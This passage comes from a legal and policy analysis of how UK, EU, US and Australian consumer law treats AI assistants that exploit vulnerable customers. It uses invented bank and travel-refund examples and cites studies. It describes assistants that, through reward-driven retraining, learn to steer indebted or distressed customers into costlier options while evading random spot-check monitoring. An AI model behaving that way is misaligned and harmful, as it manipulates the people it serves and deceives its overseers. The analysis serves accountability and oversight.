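Firms also remain responsible for outcomes when a third party delivers part of the service. A bank therefore cannot excuse its assistant's advice by saying that another company trained the model. The EU AI Act leaves more room for the operator and the developer to blame each other.

The FCA introduced the Duty without giving customers a right to sue over breaches. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about their own treatment, but they rarely know that other people got better advice, so the monitoring rules depend on the regulator to enforce them.

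### Four drivers of vulnerability

The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers names four drivers of vulnerability, which cover more people than the list in the AI Act's exploitation ban.

| Driver | What it covers | Would the AI Act's exploitation ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Illness or disability that affects everyday tasks | If it amounts to a disability |
| Life events | Bereavement, divorce, losing a job | Mostly not, though temporary unemployment may count |
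| Resilience | Little ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock | Serious debt may count |
| Capability | Poor financial or digital literacy | Not by itself |

The FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances* reports that the regulator kept its guidance unchanged after firms, consumer groups and academics said it was still useful. A definition of vulnerability this broad would be harsh if it made firms liable for every bad outcome, but it is easier to defend when it mainly serves to identify the groups firms should check on.

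### What firms do in practice

In the FCA's 2025 review, more than 85% of the retail firms surveyed said they had taken significant action to consider vulnerable customers when designing products, but only 29% said they had tested how a product affected those customers. The survey was voluntary, so the true share may be lower. The FCA also asked 29 firms for details of their monitoring, and most could not show that it worked. They often measured their own processes, such as whether staff had handled a call correctly.

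In an earlier survey of the wealth sector, 24% of portfolio managers and 49% of stockbroking firms with retail clients had not identified any vulnerable customers. Investors also experience bereavement and illness, so these firms had probably not looked very carefully.

The 2026 reviews found more evidence about vulnerable customers in firms' annual board reports, though the analysis was uneven, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026). Mortgage Solutions' *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (2026) reports that in March the FCA criticised firms that said they had "considered vulnerability" but could not point to measurable results. When the regulator asked firms how they adapted their products for vulnerable customers, many instead described how they identified those customers, according to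 Tuahene (2026), in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*.

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026) found that some firms still judged customers' outcomes by business measures such as conversion rates, the share of people who go on to buy. This would be dangerous with an adaptive assistant, because if it learned to press loans on desperate people, the conversion rate would rise and the firm would record an improvement in customers' outcomes.

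### What the regulator says about AI

The FCA has said it will not write new rules for AI and will rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty (reported in the trade publication FOW, 2026). Firms found it hard to work out what the existing rules meant for AI, and a parliamentary committee asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the treatment of vulnerable customers under the Duty is one of its three main subjects, and firms should expect closer scrutiny of their AI. In November the FCA also issued a statement on AI agents, warning firms to communicate transparently with customers (O'Hanlon, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, 2026).

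In its July review, the FCA cites with approval one firm's chatbot, which looks for keywords that suggest vulnerability and passes customers who use them to a specialist team. After the firm introduced in-app chat and then the chatbot, its average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes. This is better service, but response times do not measure whether customers were better off afterwards or whether the chatbot found the right people. It may miss someone who has just lost a spouse, for example, if they use none of the keywords.

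In 2025 the FCA commended firms that removed or relaxed targets for call times and case volumes when human staff dealt with vulnerable customers. The operator of an AI assistant that sells could similarly switch off its sales goal as soon as a customer mentions hardship. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, that goal made most models turn money worries into a selling point.

The Duty does not cover every assistant that influences people's finances. *The Mills Review* (Mills 2026), a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few realise that they would lack the usual routes to compensation. It judged the existing framework sound but recommended adapting the boundary of what it covers. Until that happens, a bank may have a duty to look after an indebted customer who uses its assistant,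 while the provider of a general-purpose chatbot giving the same advice has no such duty.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a bank's assistant helps customers who need to spread the cost of a large bill. In one month it advises 10,000 people who qualify for both a free payment plan and a loan with a £60 fee. Either would cover the bill, so the bank defines a good outcome as getting the free plan.

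| Customers | Number | Took the loan | Share | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In serious debt | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 4.6 |
| Vulnerable for another reason | 3,000 | 300 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Everyone else | 6,000 | 600 | 10% | 4.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,300 | 13% | 4.5 |

The bottom row looks fine, and the customers in debt gave the highest ratings. The bank can see the problem only when it compares them with other people who could have had the same two products. If it groups all vulnerable customers together, it finds that 700 of 4,000 (17.5%) took the loan, and a manager might dismiss the gap as noise.

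The FCA criticised one firm for combining its vulnerable customers in this way. An average can hide large differences between them. In the regulator's own consumer research, 15% of people in vulnerable circumstances said they had failed to get information they needed from a firm, compared with 13% of others. Among people who had poor health, negative life events and low resilience together, the figure was 32%.

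The assistant may not have caused the gap, because people in debt may have chosen the loan more often anyway. The bank could check how often each group took the loan in the months when human staff gave this advice. If 14% of indebted customers and 9% of the others took it then, the rates rose by 26 percentage points in the first group and 1 point in the second when the assistant arrived. The difference of 25 points represents 250 people a month, who together paid £15,000 in unnecessary fees. Paired messages would help confirm the cause.

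The bank must then address the problem, for instance by removing the sales goal or sending these customers to staff, and consider whether to refund those who have already paid. It should also repeat the comparison to check that the change worked. The FCA describes a firm that agreed a list of improvements to its live chat but later was still passing customers from one agent to another. An adaptive assistant may also have replaced the obvious sales pitch with a subtler one.

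### Companion chatbots in the United States

American legislatures have taken a narrower approach, requiring makers of companion chatbots to take particular precautions. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first comprehensive state law of this kind, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven states that had passed chatbot laws by June: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

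The table sorts some of their main duties, along with one from a narrower Tennessee law.

| Kind of duty | Example | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Washington: remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI | Everyone |
| Disclosure | California: remind users at least every three hours to take a break | Only users the company knows are minors |
| Crisis protocol | Oregon: detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation to refer the user to help | Everyone |
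| Reporting | California: from July 2027, report each year how often the chatbot referred users to crisis services | Everyone, indirectly |
| Banned technique | Washington: no asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | Only minors |
| Banned technique | Tennessee: no posing as a licensed mental health professional | Everyone |

Washington's ban on "manipulative engagement techniques" also covers imitating a romantic partner, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The ban comes closest to covering the conduct in De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps, and it leaves enforcers with much less to argue about what counts as unfair. But a model trained to keep people talking can learn a technique the law doesn't list, and this part of the law doesn't protect lonely adults.

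These statutes mostly do not cover assistants that sell things. Washington's applies to systems that create a sustained, human-like relationship with the user, and it excludes those used only for customer service (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026). It would not cover the airline's voucher assistant, and neither would the Consumer Duty, because an airline selling flights is not a financial firm.

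Injured users can sue under the Oregon and Washington laws. Oregon sets damages of $1,000 per violation and also requires annual filings, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). In Washington, a court can award up to three times the user's actual loss, with the increase capped at $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. For a user who was manipulated but lost no money, a fixed sum is worth more than a multiple of actual loss. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they work.

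The reporting duties most resemble the Consumer Duty, but they require much less. California requires companies to report the number of crisis referrals, but not to compare how different users fared. A company whose software misses most suicidal users will report few referrals and may look safer than a careful competitor. The FCA would have the same problem if it assumed that the stockbrokers who found no vulnerable clients actually had none.

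### Information that can protect or exploit

To compare outcomes by group, a company has to know who belongs to which group. A lender can easily identify customers in debt from the accounts it already has, but illness and grief are harder to identify. Only 42% of customers in vulnerable circumstances had told a financial firm about their circumstances, and a quarter were uncomfortable explaining their situation, according to the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms*.

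Software can infer what people do not say, but a sales system can use the same inferences to choose whom to pressure. Mills makes this point about personalisation generally, which can match products to people's needs or make manipulation more effective. If a bank gives its assistant a note reading "recently bereaved" so that it will be gentle with a customer, the assistant may use the note to sell that customer more.

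Privacy law restricts this kind of record. Under the UK GDPR, firms may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and they must meet extra conditions to use information about health. McGachie and Neil (2025) advise financial firms to apply the existing principles, such as fairness and transparency, to AI. A limited exception in the Data Protection Act 2018 lets a firm use health data to protect an adult whose illness or disability makes them less able to look after their finances, if it cannot reasonably obtain their consent. This leaves some room for protective monitoring, but the exception does not cover a healthy person who has just been widowed.

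Firms could keep records of vulnerability away from the people and software that sell. For example, they could let the monitoring team see who is bereaved but keep that information from the assistant and out of its training reward. This is sensible and fairly cheap, but the assistant could still pick up the same cues from the conversation, as Williams and colleagues' model did when it had no notes.

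Firms can also test with invented customers, which requires no private information. The FCA's July review describes a firm that used an AI tool to predict which messages might confuse different groups, and the tool's predictions largely matched the results of tests on people. Firms could test an assistant in a similar way with paired messages. But these tests reveal only the weaknesses that testers thought to include, so a firm would still need some figures on real customers.

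Another option is to protect all users, so that companies don't have to identify the vulnerable ones. A crisis protocol that covers everyone does not require the company to know beforehand who is depressed. Rules for minors don't have this advantage, since a company must either check everyone's age or risk missing children. California's stricter duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, which spares adults from proving their age but gives the company a reason not to ask. For finance, Mills proposes a more ambitious measure, a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. If the service had nothing to sell, its operator would have much less reason to use what it knew about users' debts to exploit them.

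### Cost and withdrawal of service

Businesses object that looking for harm is expensive. FPF's *The Rest of the West* points out that American chatbot companies face several laws at once, with overlapping but different requirements. The FCA tells small firms that they can use a few well-chosen indicators and do not need complex systems. The cost would be small for the bank in the example, because it already holds the records it would compare. It would be higher for a small lender with 20 bereaved customers a month, which might have to collect data for a year before it could tell a pattern from chance.

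The greater risk, as with other vulnerability rules, is that firms will stop serving the people they identify as vulnerable. Character.AI has already ended open-ended conversations for under-18s. The FCA's July review describes how a firm selling high-risk products looked for customers whose deposits were large for their income, and closed the accounts of those who had borrowed to fund their trading. This probably helped those customers, because they were risking money they did not have. Refusing a basic loan to someone who needs one would be harder to defend, but the Duty does not oblige a bank to lend to anyone.

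If the bank's assistant stopped offering either product to people in serious debt, the share taking the expensive loan would fall from 40% to zero, and a bank that tracked only that share could report that it had closed the gap. To catch this, the bank would also have to count how many people asked for help with a bill and got none.

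## One assistant judged under each legal test

The FCA can require a bank to compare how different groups of customers fare, but most businesses that use AI assistants are subject only to more general laws. An invented example shows how much the legal result can depend on which law applies.

A travel company that sells hotel stays and coach tours has cancelled a season of bookings and owes a million customers their money back. Each can have a $420 refund, which takes ten days to arrive, or a $150 voucher straight away. The company's assistant handles the requests and promises in its opening message to help customers choose the option that suits them best.

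After retraining on customers' ratings and the offers they accepted, the assistant treats customers differently if they mention that they are behind with their rent or debts. About 2% of customers, or 20,000 people, mention this. Some of them are grateful for anything immediate, and the assistant has learned to tell them that a voucher is something they can count on today. It steers 60% of this group into taking the voucher and recommends the refund to everybody else. The 12,000 people who take the voucher lose $270 each, or $3.24 million in total. If none of them ever use their vouchers, the total loss is $5.04 million.

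These 12,000 conversations are 1.2% of the total. Suppose the company's staff read 100 conversations at random and pass the assistant if at least 95 are satisfactory. They would find about one bad conversation on average, with a 30% chance of finding none, so the assistant would pass almost every time. If they instead read 100 conversations with customers who had mentioned money trouble, about 60 would be bad.

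The example has three versions:

- The company trained the assistant itself and never compared how different groups fared.
- The company trained the assistant itself, and its tests showed the gap between groups. It carried on.
- The company told the assistant to promote vouchers. An outside developer supplied the model and retrained it, and neither business compared groups.

### Likely results

The table covers only the travel company's liability. "Likely" means the enforcer has the better arguments, and "doubtful" means a court could reasonably decide either way.

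| Test | What would probably decide the case | Never compared groups | Saw the gap and carried on | Set a sales goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unfairness | Whether customers could reasonably have avoided the loss | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| US deception | Whether the promise of suitable advice was misleading | **Doubtful** | Likely | Likely |
| US abusiveness (federal law: only if the company were a lender; New York law: any business) | Whether the company took unreasonable advantage | **Doubtful** | Likely | Likely |
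| Australian unconscionability | How far the company departed from acceptable business behaviour | **Doubtful** | Likely | **Doubtful** |
| EU directive of 2005 | Whether the protection for vulnerable groups covers financial distress | **Doubtful** | Likely | Likely |
| UK consumer law | Whether the company should have foreseen the effect | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| EU AI Act, exploitation ban | Whether the harm was significant | **Doubtful** | **Doubtful** | **Doubtful** |
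| UK Consumer Duty (only if the company were a financial firm) | Whether the firm monitored outcomes and acted on them | Likely | Likely | Likely |

Under the American unfairness test, the company's best argument is that anyone can see that $420 is more than $150. But these customers did not know that the assistant was recommending the refund to people in less trouble, and they took the assistant's advice because the company offered it. The company could also argue that the assistant's benefits outweigh the $3.24 million loss. If it saved each of a million customers $4 worth of time, the benefit would be $4 million. But Gillis and colleagues would count only the benefits of the harmful practice, and hardly any of the people steered to the voucher benefit from it.

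All three deception cases depend heavily on the promise in the opening message. A company that never compared groups could reply that it kept its promise in 98.8% of conversations and stated both sums accurately. That reply would be much weaker from a company whose own tests had shown the promise to be false for 12,000 people, or from one that made the promise after telling the assistant to sell vouchers.

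New York's ban on abusive practices covers travel companies as well as lenders. Cubita and Turetsky (2026), in *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices*, explain that the legislature amended the law in March 2026 to bring it closer to federal law. It still contains language meant to let the attorney general sue New York businesses over harm to people elsewhere. Whether the ban covers the company that never compared groups is doubtful, because the company could argue that it can't take advantage of a weakness it hasn't noticed. The company with the sales goal fits the reliance part of the test, because it invited customers to rely on its advice and used their trust to sell vouchers.

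In Australia, the company that carried on resembles the college that dropped its safeguards. The other two may only have been careless. A sales goal adds little to the case, because promoting vouchers is ordinary business. The regulator would probably have a better chance with a claim for misleading conduct, like the one it won against Trivago.

It is unsettled whether the EU directive's vulnerability test covers financial difficulty, but an enforcer has other arguments against two of the companies. The company that saw the gap knowingly exploited people's misfortune, which counts towards finding a practice aggressive. The company with the sales goal hid that goal while promising suitable advice, which could mislead an average consumer.

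British law expressly covers vulnerability that comes from someone's circumstances. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) uses refund requests as an example. It advises businesses to have someone with suitable experience review the conversations regularly, and to fix problems especially quickly when they affect vulnerable customers. According to the law firm Ashurst, the CMA has indicated that it is probably illegal for an AI agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers.

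It is doubtful that the AI Act's exploitation ban applies in any of the three versions, because the company's knowledge does not change the size of the loss. As in the airline example, losing $270 is significant harm only for some people. The authority would need evidence about those people, and the company's logs would contain little of it.

Suppose a lender had financed the trips, and its assistant offered customers $150 off the cost of a new loan instead of $420 off their existing debt. The two finance rules would then apply. In the United States, the federal ban on abusive practices would have much the same results as New York's. In Britain, the lender would probably breach the Consumer Duty in every version, because it either never compared groups or ignored what it found.

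### Dividing liability between operator and developer

In the third version, two businesses contributed to the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a general difficulty for liability law, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and several businesses share responsibility.

An expert could measure each business's contribution by running the assistant with and without the sales goal, before and after the retraining. The invented figures below show the share of customers in financial distress whom the assistant steers to the voucher.

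| | No sales goal | Sales goal |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 2% | 15% |
| After retraining | 25% | 60% |

The goal alone adds 13 percentage points and the retraining alone adds 23, but together they add 58. The remaining 22 points, or 4,400 people, come from the combination, so a court could not assign those losses to just one business. The test would also need both businesses to cooperate, since the developer has the old model and the travel company has the instructions. The exact wording of those instructions matters. When Jiang and colleagues told the open models that the sales goal was company policy, approved by management and the legal team, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 54% to 62.5%.

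In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose duties that depend on each business's role. If different companies build a model, train it further and offer it to the public, each should take reasonable care over its own part. Designers should choose training material carefully, test thoroughly and keep updating the system. They had defamation in mind, but the scheme also fits the travel example. The developer would be responsible for careless retraining, and the travel company for adding a sales goal without checking its effects.

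British law is simpler for the customer. The CMA says a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplied the agent. The travel company would have to put things right with its customers and could then try to recover the cost from the developer under their contract.

American law on suppliers is less favourable to enforcers. In 2024 the FTC settled a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, and banned it from offering a service that wrote customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency lifted the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive: it provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that its customer will use the product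 to break the law. The agency concluded that its complaint against Rytr had alleged none of these. Some users had generated thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any illegal use, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

A travel assistant has honest uses too, so it is not inherently deceptive. But it writes its own advice and sends it straight to the customer, whereas Rytr's customers chose what to ask for and whether to publish it. That makes the developer more like a business that supplies the deceptive material than Rytr was. Published research may also give the developer reason to know of the danger. Even so, an enforcer would have a much easier case against the travel company than against the developer.

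EU product liability law would not help these customers either. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the revised Product Liability Directive and the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU never adopted, as responses to the difficulty of proving that an AI system caused harm. The revised directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a customer's $270.

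### Judging software by objective standards

In several of the doubtful cases, the company's defence is that nobody intended or noticed the steering. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, so that a company can't escape liability just because its software has no intentions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, they would have courts hold those who design, maintain and deploy a program to a standard of reasonable care instead. Where the law requires more than reasonable care from a person, such as someone who manages another's affairs, they think it should require the same when a company uses AI.

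Ayres and Balkin start with why the law ever requires a guilty mind. If people could lose a lawsuit over any honest mistake about a politician, many would stop criticising politicians. A program has no liberty to protect and does not keep quiet out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its users that protection.

Their proposal would change the result under a rule like the one in *Kakavas*, which requires a "predatory state of mind". The travel company that never compared groups would win under that rule. Under an objective standard it would probably lose, because the comparison is easy to make and the risk is publicly known.

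One objection is that people who deploy software may fear liability, even if the software cannot, and withdraw a useful assistant. The proposal could also treat software more harshly than staff. Suppose a clerk honestly but wrongly believed that vouchers suited people who were short of money. A law that requires knowledge might not make the company liable for the clerk's advice, but the proposal would make it liable for the same advice from an assistant it had carelessly failed to test. A fair reason for the difference is that a company can test software far more thoroughly than staff.

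This approach gives companies a clear reason to test. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin would go further and protect companies that take a set of reasonable steps to reduce the risk of infringement. A similar protection in consumer law would reward firms that compared groups and corrected any problems they found. However, some firms would run only the tests on the official list.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to speak of artificial intentions. They cite experiments in which AI agents stuck to goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. The travel assistant's conduct might qualify, because training reinforced steering that got vouchers accepted.

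### Comparing the model with its alternatives

Gillis and colleagues' *Algorithmic UDAP* (unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices) avoids the question of intent. It interprets the unfairness test's weighing of harm against benefit as a comparison between the model a firm used and others it could have used.

Gillis and colleagues tried this on data about income, credit risk and mortgages. For each dataset, they trained many models and kept between 250 and 464 that were reasonably accurate. They then compared the unfairness test with the discrimination-law test of disparate impact, under which a firm may have to adopt a less discriminatory model if it serves the business nearly as well. In their illustration, the disparate impact test allowed an accuracy loss of up to 2%. The unfairness test could justify a larger loss if the reduction in harm was large enough. In the credit data, some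 models almost eliminated the gap between men and women with a 4.5% loss of accuracy.

Suppose the travel company could retrain its assistant without counting accepted offers, and that doing so cut the steering from 60% to 3% while lowering the average customer rating from 4.60 to 4.58. The change would save customers in distress about $3.1 million, with a barely noticeable drop in satisfaction. Under this approach, the original assistant would be unfair regardless of what anyone at the company knew.

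The method is less precise than it looks, because regulators would still have to decide how much harm justifies a given loss of performance. Gillis and colleagues also present their formulas as one possible interpretation, and they studied predictions about borrowers, not conversations.

A company cannot use ignorance as a defence under this approach, but it may still benefit from ignorance, because evidence of a better alternative usually comes from the company's own experiments. If it never trained another version, an enforcer would have to train one, perhaps without access to the training data. Companies would have a stronger reason to test if courts made them show that they had looked for a less harmful version. Discrimination law partly does this by requiring a firm to justify its practice once the other side has shown a disparity.

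### Keeping fault

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that long-standing general law can handle AI and that new statutes often do more harm than good. Under American negligence law, injured people can recover damages only if someone wronged them. If nobody did, or they cannot prove it, Dickinson considers private insurance a more efficient way to cover the loss than liability without fault.

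This would not protect the company that saw the gap and changed nothing. In Dickinson's discussion of defamation, a developer is liable if its model is defectively designed, or if it learns of a false statement and keeps publishing it. By the same reasoning, the company that never compared groups would be liable if a careful company would have compared them.

Dickinson also points to res ipsa loquitur, a doctrine under which a court presumes carelessness if an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. The defendant must then show that it took care. If courts extended this doctrine to consumer cases, the travel company would have to explain why its assistant steered 60% of people in distress and nobody else. But such a gap may not ordinarily come from carelessness, since the safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried often failed.

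The argument for requiring fault is strongest when a company has made a real effort to find problems. Suppose it tested the assistant with paired messages about debt, illness and grief and found no problem, because the model was responding to something nobody had thought of, such as whether a customer wrote after midnight. A penalty would punish the company for bad luck, but making it pay the refund is different, because it still has the money it should have paid out. Insurance is a poor substitute for that refund, because few people insure against bad advice about refunds, and people behind on their rent are among the least likely to.

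*Acting with AI* (2026) also bases liability mainly on fault when people and AI systems cause harm together, and leaves strict liability mainly for cases in which the system is purely a tool. It accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when there is no evidence of how the person and the system interacted. A customer's chat with the travel assistant normally leaves a transcript, so that exception might rarely apply.

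A legal test that requires fault may protect fewer companies as research accumulates. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that AI tools' invention of legal citations is a foreseeable engineering risk if it follows predictably from a model's architecture and input. Learned targeting is partly foreseeable too, because it follows from the reward used in training.

If a fault rule counts only actual knowledge, a company is better off not looking for problems. If fault also includes what a careful company would have discovered, the rule gives companies much the same incentive to test as Ayres and Balkin's standard. The two rules then differ mainly over a company that tested properly and still missed the problem.

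### Refunds and penalties

The travel company could repay the $3.24 million without waiting for claims, because it has logs of which customers mentioned money trouble and took the voucher. A few of those customers might have preferred the voucher anyway. The company could offer each customer in that group the difference, or the full $420 in exchange for an unused voucher.

Refunds alone would not deter much. If regulators uncovered only one in four schemes like this, refunds would cost the company $810,000 on average, leaving it $2.43 million ahead. Its expected profit would fall to zero only if it had to pay four times its gain whenever it was caught.

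In the United States, the FTC often cannot impose a penalty. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) notes that the agency had no authority to fine the dating site OkCupid for the deceptive practices it alleged. New York customers can sue for deception themselves, and according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349*, a court can triple their damages, up to $1,000, if the violation was willful or knowing. A customer who lost $270 could then receive $810, and the court could also award their lawyer's fees. Because tripled damages require a willful or knowing violation, the company has a reason not to run the test that would show the gap.

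The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For a travel company with a turnover of $500 million, the maximum is $50 million, more than 15 times the gain from the vouchers. With a maximum that high, the CMA has plenty of room to reduce the fine for a company that found the problem, stopped it and repaid its customers. Without such a reduction, a company that discovers a problem may be tempted to fix it quietly without compensating the customers it has already harmed.

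### Deleting or retraining the model

Neither a refund nor a fine changes what the assistant has learned. American regulators have sometimes ordered a company to delete a model, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the FTC's 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, which required the company to delete algorithms derived from illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum had to destroy, within 90 days, models built on wrongly collected user data.

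The FTC may be moving away from deletion as a remedy. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that in March 2026 commissioner Mark Meador called such deletions "the more extreme measures" but said that all options remained available. The same day, the agency announced its settlement with OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai. Reuters reports that OkCupid agreed not to misrepresent its privacy policies, and that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, later deleted three million photos and the models trained on them.

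All these companies deleted models because of where the data came from. The travel company may have collected its ratings lawfully, so a court would instead have to justify deletion on the ground that the model had learned to harm people. Deletion could also fail to solve the problem, because a new model trained with the same reward would probably learn the same behaviour.

A better order would require the company to return to the version it used before the retraining, change the reward, and compare groups before releasing another update. OpenAI restored its previous GPT-4o model in about a day. The travel company would lose any other improvements from the retraining, but it would not have to build an assistant from scratch.

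Engineers can also try unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data without starting again. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) says this could be cheaper and more precise than deletion, but that a court or regulator would have to consider whether a given method is feasible and works well enough. Unlearning seems a poor fit for the travel assistant, because removing the 12,000 bad conversations might leave many milder ones that taught the model the same behavior, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered their training data.

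The company could check the correction at fairly low cost by testing 300 randomly chosen conversations with customers who had mentioned money trouble. If it found no steering, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate in that group was below 1%. If it sampled from all customers instead, it would need to read about 15,000 conversations to find 300 from that group.

An order against the travel company would not be enough if an outside developer controlled the model. Even if the company dropped its sales goal, on the invented figures the assistant would still steer 25% of customers in distress, or 5,000 people. The court would also have to order the developer to correct the assistant, and the developer might supply the same model to dozens of other businesses. If it had stored the retraining as a separate add-on for this client, it could remove the add-on without changing the main model.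 Otherwise it would have to correct the model for all of those businesses, whose customers might have been getting the same bad advice.
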